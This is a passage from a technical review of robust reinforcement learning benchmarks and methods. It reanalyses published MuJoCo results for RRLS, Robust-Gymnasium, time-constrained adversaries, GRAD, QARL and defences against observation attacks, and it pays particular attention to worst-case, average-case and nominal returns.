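| Walker 3 | Friction 0.1–4.0 (0.7) | Torso mass 0.1–5.0 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |

Some of these robots differ greatly from the default. For example, Ant's front left leg can have a mass of 3.0, which is 75 times its default mass and nine times the default mass of the torso.

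The suite also has force sets modelled on RARL's, which limit each force component to between −3 and 3. An adversary can push on the torso and two limbs of Ant, HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup, on Walker's leg and foot, on Hopper's foot and on the pendulum's pole.

As in the 2022 study, the suite tests each policy on a grid of evenly spaced parameter values. Experimenters can choose how fine the grid is.

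Zouitine and colleagues compared TD3, DR, M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP on the three-parameter sets, leaving out InvertedPendulum. They trained each method for five million steps from ten random seeds and tested each policy for five episodes per robot. All the methods were versions of TD3 with networks of the same size. Plain TD3 and NR-MDP trained on the default robot, although NR-MDP's adversary interfered with the commands sent to the robot. DR and M2TD3 trained on altered robots. The experiments use the parameter sets, so RARL's adversary probably altered masses and friction during the episode instead of pushing the robot.

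### Scores relative to TD3 and M2TD3

Returns on the five tasks have very different scales, so Zouitine and colleagues convert them to a common score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|},$$

where $v$ is a method's worst-case or average-case return on one task. On Hopper, for example, the worst-case return was 69.3 for TD3, 273.6 for M2TD3 and 245.0 for DR. DR's score is therefore

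$$\frac{245.0-69.3}{|273.6-69.3|}=\frac{175.7}{204.3}\approx 0.86,$$

which means that DR achieved 86% of M2TD3's improvement over TD3. TD3 always scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 wherever it beats TD3. The mean scores over the five tasks were as follows.

| | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| Average case | 0 | 1.68 | 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.58 |

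The next table gives the returns behind these scores, with the worst case first and the average case second in each cell.

| Task | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 20 / 7,501 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 960 / 4,651 | −745 / 4,198 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2,351 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 2,032 / 4,001 | −212 / 207 | −819 / 1,389 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 245 / 1,688 | 274 / 1,193 | 170 / 276 | 6 / 340 |
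| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 / 100,533 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 48,318 / 92,972 |
| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 2,214 / 4,311 | 360 / 2,493 | 16 / 1,501 |

A one-unit difference in worst-case score corresponds to 2,446 points of return on Ant but only 204 on Hopper. M2TD3 scores 1.0 on Hopper with a worst-case return of 274, which is so low that the robot must fall early in the episode.

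M2TD3's worst-case advantage over DR comes mainly from Ant and HumanoidStandup, which account for about four fifths of the gap between M2TD3's 1.0 and DR's 0.52. The reported spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, so dividing them by $\sqrt{10}$ gives standard errors. M2TD3 leads by 9.6 standard errors on Ant, 1.8 on Walker and less than one on Hopper and HumanoidStandup, while DR is slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. DR's average-case lead is much clearer, exceeding four standard errors on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

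HumanoidStandup distorts the worst-case scores because its returns vary so much between runs. The standard deviation on this task is 24,317 points for M2TD3 and 30,049 for DR, or 3.3 and 4.1 on the normalized scale. Zouitine and colleagues warn that such spreads prevent firm conclusions. The scale itself is also uncertain here, because its unit is M2TD3's gain over TD3, and that gain of 7,324 points is only 0.8 standard errors. NR-MDP's score of −2.22 is a fairly solid loss divided by this very uncertain gain, and it accounts for most of NR-MDP's overall mean of −0.58. Without HumanoidStandup, the mean worst-case scores are 0.64 for DR, 0.30 for RARL and −0.18 for NR-MDP.

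RARL had a higher worst-case return than TD3 on all five tasks, though often only slightly. Its average-case return was far lower than TD3's on HalfCheetah and Hopper, somewhat lower on Walker, and higher on HumanoidStandup and Ant. Zouitine and colleagues take the low averages as a sign that robust algorithms can produce policies of little practical use.

They suggest that HalfCheetah needs no conservative value function because the robot is well balanced even when its mass or the friction changes, which would explain DR's success there. They cite a 2021 study by Moskovitz and colleagues with similar findings. The changes still harm plain TD3, which averages only 2,351 over the altered robots and runs backward on the worst one. A more plausible explanation for DR's success is that a single policy can run reasonably well on most of these robots if it has trained on them, and that training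 on randomly altered robots is enough to find such a policy.

### Average-case return and the default robot

None of these figures is a nominal return, and the average-case return is a particularly poor substitute. On HalfCheetah, robots within 20% of the default on all three parameters make up about 0.24% of the set. If a policy lost 10,000 points on every one of them, its average would fall by about 24 points. DR's average is 2.6 times TD3's on this task, but TD3 may be much faster on the default robot.

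The worst-case returns again put only a loose limit on how much nominal return is lost. M2TD3's worst-case return on HalfCheetah is 2,032, which shows only that its nominal return is at most 80% below TD3's nominal return in the 2022 study by Tanabe and colleagues.

The training curves for Walker are weak evidence that M2TD3 has a higher nominal return than TD3. TD3 and DR improved quickly at first and RARL much later, but M2TD3 had the highest return after five million steps. If the curves record return on the robots that each method trained on, M2TD3 did better on difficult robots than TD3 did on the default one, so it would probably also do better than TD3 on the default one.

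The results for NR-MDP are more informative about nominal return, because Zouitine and colleagues also tested it against the adversary from its training, which blends its own commands with the policy's. As in the RACER tests, the nominal return is at least as high as the return under attack if the adversary has trained properly, because the adversary could always leave the policy's command unchanged by copying it. The table compares the returns under attack with NR-MDP's average return over the altered robots and with TD3's nominal return from 2022.

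| Task | NR-MDP, own adversary | NR-MDP, altered robots | TD3, nominal (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 | 3,020 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | 10,200 |
| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 3,010 |
| HumanoidStandup | 93,700 | 92,972 | 108,000 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 | 4,080 |

On four of the five robots, NR-MDP scored higher under attack than TD3 did undisturbed. This makes a large nominal loss unlikely there, but it doesn't prove a nominal gain, since the returns come from different studies and NR-MDP probably trained for longer. NR-MDP's low RRLS scores therefore reflect a failure to cope with changed masses and friction, which it never trained on, and provide almost no evidence about its nominal return.

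The HalfCheetah result indicates that a version of NR-MDP built on TD3 can make the default robot run fast. In the 2025 re-run by Nie and colleagues, however, the action-robust methods scored 85% below TD3 on the same task. That loss may be due more to the learning algorithm or its settings than to interference with the commands, although a weaker adversary in RRLS could also explain the difference.

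RARL's returns against its own adversary were lower than NR-MDP's on every robot except HumanoidStandup, and it averaged −74 on HalfCheetah. Zouitine and colleagues caution against ranking the two methods on this test because their adversaries have different powers.

### The same tasks in 2022 and 2024

Tanabe and colleagues tested TD3, DR and M2TD3 on the same three-parameter sets in 2022, two years before RRLS. Each cell below gives the 2022 average-case return first and the RRLS return second.

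| Task | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 316 / 2,600 | 3,620 / 7,501 | 2,660 / 5,577 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,470 / 2,351 | 5,540 / 6,170 | 3,790 / 4,001 |
| Hopper | 1,150 / 733 | 1,500 / 1,688 | 850 / 1,193 |
| HumanoidStandup | 101,000 / 100,533 | 104,000 / 110,940 | 109,000 / 109,598 |
| Walker | 2,600 / 2,965 | 4,480 / 4,611 | 4,270 / 4,311 |

The HalfCheetah averages differ by only 5–11% between the two studies, and M2TD3 and DR also have nearly the same averages on Walker. The worst-case returns on HalfCheetah, however, are about twice as high in RRLS as in the 2022 study. M2TD3 scored 930 in 2022 and 2,032 in RRLS, and DR scored 1,090 and 2,211. Both gaps are around four standard errors. A coarser test grid in RRLS could produce this pattern, because it might miss the most damaging combination of friction and mass without changing the average much.

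On Ant, all three methods' average scores were over 2,000 points higher in RRLS. All three rose, which suggests that the simulated robot or the evaluation differed between the studies. M2TD3's worst-case score rose proportionally more, from 100 to 2,323. Ant is the only task in RRLS where M2TD3 clearly beats DR in the worst case, and it is also the task where the two studies disagree most.

On Hopper, the 2022 study and RRLS rank TD3 and M2TD3 in opposite orders. TD3 had the higher average return in 2022 (1,150 against 850), but M2TD3 did in RRLS (1,193 against 733). These leads were 1.9 and 3.2 standard errors, so random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. TD3 may have trained for longer in RRLS, which could have lowered its score, because a policy trained longer on one robot can become more dependent on that robot's exact weight. That wouldn't explain why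 M2TD3 improved, since both studies trained it for five million steps with the official code.

Applying the RRLS formula to the 2022 returns shows how much the overall scores depend on such details. DR's mean worst-case score drops from 0.52 to about 0.11, largely because its worst case was below TD3's on Ant and HumanoidStandup in 2022, and its average-case score falls from 1.68 to about 1.28. M2TD3's average-case score is 0.6 instead of 1.0 because it scores −1 on Hopper. M2TD3 still has the better worst-case score and DR the better average-case score, but the size of either lead is unreliable.

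### Disturbances in Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of tasks than RRLS. It contains over 60 tasks from 11 existing sets. These tasks include the MuJoCo robots, mazes, robot arms and hands, a humanoid with two dexterous hands, walking with safety limits, and tasks in which several learners control different joints of one robot.

Robust-Gymnasium can disturb a policy's observations, its actions, or the robot and its surroundings, for example by changing the torso length, gravity or wind. Unlike RRLS, it can also alter the reward that the learning algorithm receives. Experimenters can combine these disturbances and apply them at every step, once per episode or at some other interval.

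Gu and colleagues distinguish four modes of disturbance:

- random noise, usually from a normal or uniform distribution;
- adversarial disturbance, which an algorithm chooses to lower the return;
- internal shifts in the robot's own dynamics, such as a longer torso;
- external changes, such as a moved table or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

One of the adversaries is a large language model. It is given a description of the setting, the current state and the last two rewards, and is asked for a slightly altered state, which the policy receives in place of the real one. On Ant, with attacks every 100 steps and changes limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, this lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise from the same range. Attacks every 500 steps lowered it less. These runs lasted only 400,000 steps, so the results reflect how attacks slow early learning more than how they affect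 a finished policy.

The timing of the disturbance matters most for measuring how much robust training reduces nominal return. Gu and colleagues call an evaluation in-training if the disturbance is present during both training and testing, and post-training if it is present only during testing. Measuring the nominal return of a policy trained for robustness requires training with the disturbance and testing without it, which neither setting does.

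| | Undisturbed test | Disturbed test |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed training | Nominal return of standard policy | Post-training evaluation |
| Disturbed training | Nominal return of robust policy | In-training evaluation |

### PPO, SAC and OMPO under disturbance

Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah for three million steps with three seeds. The standard policy had a nominal return of 5,751. At test time, they added zero-mean Gaussian noise to its observations or commands.

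| Noise in the test | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| On observations | 901 (−84%) | 616 (−89%) |
| On commands | 3,790 (−34%) | 3,072 (−47%) |

Noise in the observations reduced return far more than noise of the same level in the actions, though the two levels aren't strictly comparable because actions range from −1 to 1 while positions and velocities have their own scales. PPO also lost return when the same noise was present throughout training, but Gu and colleagues report that it lost less than when the noise was present only during testing. They show the in-training results only as curves.

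The results for the other two algorithms are also reported only as curves. SAC's return on HalfCheetah fell with observation noise of 0.01 and 0.1. Occupancy-Matching Policy Optimization (OMPO), a 2024 method designed for changing dynamics, scored significantly lower on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when the torso and foot changed length. In the Ant experiment, gravity varied between 9.81 and 19.62, never falling below normal and averaging 50% above it. Ant may be unable to run as fast under these conditions with any policy, so the drop in return combines the effect of a harder task with any weakness of OMPO. The drop also doesn't measure a loss of nominal return, because the test included the disturbance.

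### Two gains from disturbance in training

In one experiment, Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with noise added to the rewards, then measured the policies' nominal return, without any disturbance. The return was 6,812 with a noise level of 0.1 and 6,351 with 0.15, which is 18% and 10% higher than the 5,751 from standard training. They suggest that training with disturbances may improve return in ideal conditions.

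The experiment gives little support for that idea. PPO earned nearly 6 points per step on this task, so noise of 0.1 changes a typical reward by about 2%. It's hard to see how so small a change could raise return by 18%, especially since the larger noise level gave the smaller gain. With three seeds per setting, differences of this size could easily be chance. All three returns are also far below the roughly 10,000 that TD3 reaches on HalfCheetah, so a lucky run has plenty of room to improve on the baseline. Reward noise also doesn't prepare a policy for conditions it meets after training, because a trained policy acts on the state and never receives the reward.

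The other gain comes from a safety task on Walker, where the policy must earn a high return while keeping a separate running cost, such as a penalty for moving too fast, below a limit. Gu and colleagues trained two algorithms for such problems, CRPO and PCRPO, with noise of 0.15 or 0.3 on either the commands or the cost signal. CRPO's return dropped quickly, but PCRPO's was higher with the noise than without it. Gu and colleagues again take this as a sign that suitable disturbances can help training.

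These returns appear only as curves, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The test with noisy commands kept the noise on, so it gives a perturbed return. Noise on the cost signal does not affect the robot or its motors, so that test's return is effectively nominal. But a method that balances return against a cost can also raise its return by letting the cost grow, and noisy cost readings might have that effect. Observation noise at a level of 0.3 lowered the return of both PCRPO and CRPO.

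## Limits on the adversary: slower, weaker or adaptive perturbations

On the altered HalfCheetahs in RRLS, RARL averaged 207 and plain TD3 averaged 2,351, so training against an adversary lowered return on the robots it was meant to prepare the policy for. RARL's adversary could make the torso heavy at one step and light at the next, which does not happen on a real robot. Some of the lost return may therefore come from preparing for impossible changes rather than from robustness itself. Researchers have tested this by limiting how fast the adversary's perturbations can change, how strong they can be or how well it chooses them. Slowing RARL's adversary raised its average from 207 to 6,093. However, few of these studies measure nominal return properly, and on Ant, training against the slower adversary left the policy unprepared for the worst-case robots.

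### An adversary that moves slowly

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, rescale each uncertain mass or friction coefficient to run from 0 to 1, and write $\psi$ for the robot's current parameters. At every step the adversary picks a small change $b$, no larger than $L$, and the parameters become $\psi+b$. The value of a state under optimal play is then

$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{a}\,\min_{\|b\|\le L}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_{\psi+b}}\,v(s',\psi+b)\Big].$$

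In training, $L$ was 0.001, so the adversary needed a full episode of 1,000 steps to move one parameter across its full range.

The best action in this equation depends on $\psi$, so the researchers trained three versions of the method that differ in what the policy observes:

- Oracle-TC receives the state and the exact parameters.
- Stacked-TC receives the state plus the previous state and action, from which a network might infer the parameters. A heavy torso, for example, accelerates less under the same torque.
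- Vanilla TC receives only the state, like RARL and M2TD3.

Only Oracle-TC has a proof that its value estimates converge. For the other two, Zouitine and colleagues prove that the worst-case value changes gradually over time, but the bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities that shift by up to 0.001 per step, it allows a change of 9.9 per step. Values can't exceed 100, so after 11 steps the bound is larger than any possible change.

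They applied each version to both RARL and M2TD3, using the three-parameter sets and training length from RRLS. The table gives average-case returns for the vanilla versions. Its last row is the mean normalized score, where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Task | RARL | TC-RARL | DR | M2TD3 | TC-M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,651 | 7,559 | 7,501 | 5,577 | 7,367 |
| HalfCheetah | 207 | 6,093 | 6,170 | 4,001 | 8,468 |
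| Hopper | 276 | 1,558 | 1,688 | 1,193 | 2,757 |
| HumanoidStandup | 104,765 | 108,636 | 110,940 | 109,598 | 130,305 |
| Walker | 2,493 | 4,325 | 4,611 | 4,311 | 5,071 |
| Mean score | −0.30 | 1.53 | 1.68 | 1.0 | 2.91 |

RARL gives the cleanest test of the speed limit. Slowing the adversary raised RARL's average on every task, though on HumanoidStandup the gain was smaller than the noise. On HalfCheetah, an Oracle policy, which receives the exact parameters as input, still averaged only 36 when trained against the free adversary, compared with 9,474 when trained against the slow one. This rules out the policy's inability to observe changes in the robot as the reason RARL fails.

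TC-RARL's averages are nearly the same as DR's, though, differing by less than two standard errors on every task. That makes sense if each training episode starts from a random robot, since a robot that changes by at most 0.001 per step is almost fixed. Slowing RARL's adversary this much seems to have made RARL effectively the same as DR.

TC-M2TD3 did much better than DR on HalfCheetah and Hopper, which is surprising because DR is trained to maximize exactly this average. The critic may explain the gap, because TC-M2TD3's critic receives the robot's parameters and can separate the effect of a bad action from that of a heavy torso. TC-RARL's critic, and presumably DR's, does not receive them. The study has no DR policy whose critic receives the parameters, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the slow adversary.

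The comparison with M2TD3 is also harder to interpret than it looks. M2TD3 already keeps the parameters fixed within each episode, so its policy never trained on a robot whose torso changed while it was moving. Its average is probably lower because it spends the second half of training near the worst-case parameters. TC-M2TD3 also replaces M2TD3's five candidate worst cases with an adversary network.

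Extra information made less difference than the choice of adversary. Oracle-TC-M2TD3 had a mean average-case score of 3.12, against 2.91 for the vanilla version. The stacked version beat the vanilla version on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but its mean score was 2.23 because it did badly on HumanoidStandup.

None of these figures is a nominal return, but TC-M2TD3 probably performs well on the default robots too, because its average over the altered ones is high. On HalfCheetah, that average is 83% of the 10,200 that TD3 reached on the default robot in a 2022 study, compared with 39% for M2TD3. On Ant, HumanoidStandup and Walker, TC-M2TD3's average is above TD3's nominal return from the same study.

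### Slow attacks on commands and sensors

A speed limit doesn't always make the adversary easier to resist. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limit attacks on commands and observations in a similar way. The perturbation $p_t$ must satisfy

$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon,$$

with $\bar\epsilon$ usually a fifth of $\epsilon$. Reversing a full-strength perturbation then takes at least ten steps. Wind behaves like this, since a gust from the south rarely becomes a gust from the north a fraction of a second later. A steady push to one side may topple a robot that could survive pushes alternating between left and right.

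In one test, the 2022 defence WocaR-PPO did worse against an attacker with a tight speed limit than against attackers with looser ones. This couldn't happen if all the attackers were optimal, because a faster attacker could also use the slow attack. The faster attackers must have missed it, presumably because they had a larger space of attacks to search.

The method of Liang and colleagues, GRAD, trains a growing collection of policies and adversaries:

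1. Play every policy against every adversary and record the returns.
2. Compute an equilibrium mixture for each side, meaning a set of probabilities for choosing among its members such that neither side gains by changing its own.
3. Train a new policy against adversaries drawn from their mixture, train a new adversary against policies drawn from theirs, and add both to the collection.
4. Repeat until the newcomers bring little improvement.

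Old adversaries stay in the collection, so a policy is less likely than in RARL to unlearn its defence against them.

The table compares the nominal returns of GRAD and the better of two versions of RNAC-PPO, another robust method. The last two columns give returns under a slow attack on observations, in which the speed limit applies to the mean of the last ten perturbations. In the Humanoid task, a three-dimensional humanoid learns to walk.

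| Task | RNAC-PPO, nominal | GRAD, nominal | Best other method, attacked | GRAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,502 | 3,482 | 2,334 | 2,869 |
| Walker | 4,322 | 4,359 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,569 | 6,047 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | – | – | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | – | – | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead under attack was largest on Humanoid, at 36%. When the attacks targeted Humanoid's commands instead, GRAD led the other methods by 40% with the speed limit and by 17% without it. So in these tests, training against slow attacks did not leave GRAD vulnerable to fast ones. Liang and colleagues describe GRAD's undisturbed performance on Humanoid as strong, but they show it only in a plot.

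The comparison is with other robust methods, so it doesn't measure how much nominal return GRAD loses relative to standard training. In other studies plain PPO reached 3,180 on Hopper, 4,324 on Walker and 5,751 on HalfCheetah, which makes a large loss unlikely. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on those three tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the baselines that alternate between policy and adversary trained for 2 to 10 million. Some of GRAD's lead could therefore come from longer training.

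### Adjusting the adversary during training

Liu and colleagues, who found that a strong action adversary lowered return and a weak one did not, let the strength vary. Their method, A2P-SAC, blends the adversary's command with the policy's as NR-MDP does, but updates the adversary's share $\epsilon$ by

$$\epsilon\leftarrow\epsilon+c\,\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d-d)\,\sigma\big(|\bar d-d|\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two commands, $\bar d$ its moving average, $c$ a step size and $\sigma$ presumably the logistic function. The share grows when the commands are closer together than usual and shrinks when they are further apart. (The paper's prose describes the reverse.) Nothing in the rule measures return, so a policy that starts to fail doesn't automatically face a weaker attack.

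Over a million training steps, A2P-SAC's learning curves stayed close to plain SAC's on most of the four tasks, while a version with a fixed adversarial share had lower curves. A2P-SAC also did better than both when mass and friction changed, most visibly on Hopper and Walker. The paper tabulates nominal returns only for Hopper, where A2P-SAC reached 3,043 undisturbed and 2,621 under an attack on its observations.

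The $\beta=1$ result in that table also looks like an accidental control. The setting $\beta$ determines how slowly the moving average changes, and at $\beta=1$ the average stays at its starting value of zero. By the printed formula, $\epsilon$ can then only fall, so the method soon becomes plain SAC unless $c$ is tiny. The returns at $\beta=1$ were 2,972 undisturbed and 2,566 attacked, practically the same as at the recommended $\beta=0.5$. If the code follows the formula, the adaptive adversary neither lowered nominal return on Hopper nor improved resistance to this attack.

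Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, leave the adversary's maximum force alone and limit how well it chooses. Their method, QARL, gives the adversary a temperature $\tau$ and makes it pick a push $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(-J(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

where $J$ is the robot's expected return after that push. Suppose one push lowers the return by 10 points more than another. At a temperature of 100 the adversary picks it 1.1 times as often, at 10 it does so 2.7 times as often, and at 1 about 22,000 times as often. Training starts at a high temperature with nearly random pushes. The algorithm then lowers the temperature as long as the robot's return under attack stays above a floor.

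QARL's adversary is meant to be as strong as RARL's by the end of training. Both methods finish with the same objective, so if QARL keeps more return, RARL's loss of return must come from how it trains. Reddi and colleagues compared both methods with SAC on 15 tasks.

| Method | Performance relative to SAC | Robustness relative to SAC |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noisy (Langevin) updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
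| Attack strength raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Maximum force raised by QARL's rule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Robustness here means return under changed conditions such as mass and friction, with no adversary. The meaning of "performance" is less clear. Reddi and colleagues say their main test uses a newly trained adversary, but they also say that the other methods lost nominal performance. If the "performance" column records return without an adversary, QARL's nominal return is about 4% higher than SAC's and RARL's is about 6% lower. If it records return under attack, we can infer little about nominal return from it, because SAC's score would also have been measured under attack.

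Starting with weak forces is not enough on its own. The force curriculum, the fourth method in the table, begins with almost no force and uses the same rule for progress as QARL, but it did worse than SAC on both measures. QARL's random pushes may matter because they expose its policy to full-strength forces from the beginning, whereas the force curriculum first trains a policy for calm conditions and then has to change it.

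### Attacks that leave part of the return attainable

A single limit on strength can be too lenient in one place and too harsh in another. A robot on open ground can recover from a large disturbance that would be fatal on a narrow bridge. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set the limit by its effect on return. After any action $a$ in state $s$, an attack $\xi$ must satisfy

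$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

The $Q$ terms are, in order, the best returns any policy could achieve under this attack, under the worst attack and under no attack. If the best achievable return is 20 under the worst attack and 100 under no attack, and $\alpha$ is 0.6, then a return of at least 68 must still be achievable under this attack.

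Under this rule, a policy that is optimal against the harshest permitted attack should switch to a safer action roughly when the worst-case gain exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the nominal loss. At $\alpha=0.6$, it gives up 100 points of nominal return only if it gains more than about 150 points in the worst case. In a small grid world with a goal and several traps, ordinary worst-case planning was so cautious that it never took the path to the goal, while planning with $\alpha=0.3$ reached it.

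Neural networks can't compute these best returns exactly, so Schott and colleagues train a critic to predict the return at each attack strength and use it to find the largest strength that satisfies the rule. They draw the strength used in training from an exponential distribution, with only 1% of draws above this limit. The average draw is about a fifth of the limit, so most training attacks are mild.

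The experiments tested the method on HalfCheetah with attacks on observations. A SAC policy trained for 20 million steps without attacks and then for 30 million with them, with three seeds per setting. Policies trained at one constant attack strength did well at that strength but poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Training at random strengths gave broader protection. In the main comparison, the policy with $\alpha=0.6$ scored higher than both kinds at every attack strength and with no attack. Under other types of attack, some constant-strength and random-strength baselines scored slightly higher at particular strengths, but they scored lower with no attack or under stronger attacks.

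All these results are reported as plots, and the nominal advantage is relative to other policies trained under attack. Measuring how much training under attack reduces nominal return would require a SAC policy trained for 30 million additional undisturbed steps. Schott and colleagues also searched over more settings for their own method than for the baselines, and with three seeds this could account for small leads.

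### What the slow adversary misses

The clearest evidence on what a limited adversary gives up comes from the worst fixed robots in the time-constrained study.

| Task | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 | TC-M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 20 | 2,323 | −271 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 | 3,287 |
| Hopper | 69 | 245 | 274 | 333 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 | 73,428 |
| Walker | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 | 2,604 |
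| Mean score | 0 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 1.02 |

TC-M2TD3 and M2TD3 have almost the same mean score but differ sharply on two tasks. TC-M2TD3 scores 1.06 lower on Ant (12 standard errors) and 0.49 higher on HalfCheetah (5.4 standard errors). Small gains on the other three tasks, each within the noise, offset the rest of the loss on Ant. TC-M2TD3's score on Ant is −0.06, so its worst case there is no better than that of a policy with no robust training.

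The speed limit probably explains this failure. The worst Ants are likely to be in a corner of the parameter set, where several masses are extreme at once. If $L$ limits straight-line distance, the adversary needs about 870 steps to get from the middle of the set to a corner, so the policy rarely trains there for long. M2TD3, by contrast, is designed to return to the worst robots it has found.

The study's own test with a slow adversary doesn't reveal the problem. Zouitine and colleagues spent five million steps training a new adversary, with the same speed limit, against each finished policy. TC-M2TD3 scored 7,181 on Ant in this test, 3% below its average over fixed robots, although it scores −271 on at least one fixed robot. If episodes in this test also start from random robots, the reported "worst case" is close to an average.

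They also tested drift 100 times faster than in training, but in random directions. TC-M2TD3 scored 2,157 on Hopper and 4,931 on Walker, compared with 1,018 and 4,176 for M2TD3. The study doesn't include a fast adversary trained to lower the return, which would be a much harder test for policies trained only against slow change.

Slowing the adversary therefore removed the losses in average return that RARL had caused, but it also reduced robustness to extreme versions of the Ant robot. On Ant, M2TD3's average return is 1,790 points lower than TC-M2TD3's, while its return on the worst robot is 2,594 points higher. If every episode used either a typical robot or the worst one, M2TD3 would have the higher expected return only if the worst robot appeared in more than about 41% of episodes.

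## Corrupted sensor readings: robustness to observation attacks

When only the sensor readings are wrong, the fastest gait is still physically possible, and the policy just has to produce it despite the errors. Studies of this problem usually report both nominal and attacked returns, so the loss in nominal return is easy to calculate. Compared with PPO, the better methods lose little nominal return, and on Hopper they gain some. On HalfCheetah, however, SAC's return is nearly twice PPO's, and the most robust policy's nominal return is 45% lower than SAC's.

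### A false state, an unchanged robot

At each step the attacker takes the true state $s$ and passes the policy a false one, $\hat s$, in which no component is off by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)=\{x:\|x-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}.$$

The simulator still computes the next state and the reward from the true state. Most studies use the same limits: 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant.

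Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, distinguish two reasons why such small errors do damage. The network may output very different torques for nearly identical states, or the behavior itself may be fragile even if the network is smooth. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate fragile behavior with a choice between a short, narrow bridge, which is better in clear weather, and a long, wide one, which is better in fog. Smoothing the network need not reduce nominal return, but choosing the long bridge always does.

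Zhang and colleagues search for the strongest attack on a finished policy by training an adversary against it, as in the tests with pushes, but the adversary now chooses the false state. Their attack, SA-RL, made standard Ant and HalfCheetah policies run backward, while an earlier attack had only stopped them. The PA-AD attack, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), learns which action to provoke and then looks for a false state that provokes it. On Ant, its attacker chooses only 8 numbers per step instead of 111. Robust Sarsa (RS) trains a critic and uses it to find false readings that lead to bad actions. Studies run several attacks and report the lowest return.

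### Three defences

SA-PPO, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), penalizes jaggedness. It adds to PPO's loss the term

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how much the false reading changes the policy's action probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The robot itself practises on true readings. Too large a $\lambda$ ruins the policy, since one that outputs the same action in every state incurs no penalty and can't walk.

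The theory behind the penalty is loose. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct an error in the original bound and prove that an attack lowers discounted return by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{TV}\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $D_{TV}$ runs from 0 for identical action probabilities to 1 for non-overlapping ones. With $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$. No attack can lower the return by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the average $D_{TV}$ is below 1%.

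ATLA, Zhang and colleagues' method, alternates between training the policy and training an attacker, as RARL does, but its attacker falsifies sensor readings instead of pushing the agent. Training the attacker roughly doubles the number of simulator steps. Zhang and colleagues also give the policy a memory, because earlier readings can help it estimate the true state. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* points out that a policy may still adapt to the particular attacker it trained with.

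WocaR needs no attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, some of whom later developed GRAD, first compute a range $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$ that contains every action a permitted false reading could trigger. A second critic then learns the return if the worst of these actions occurs at every future step, using the target

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a').$$

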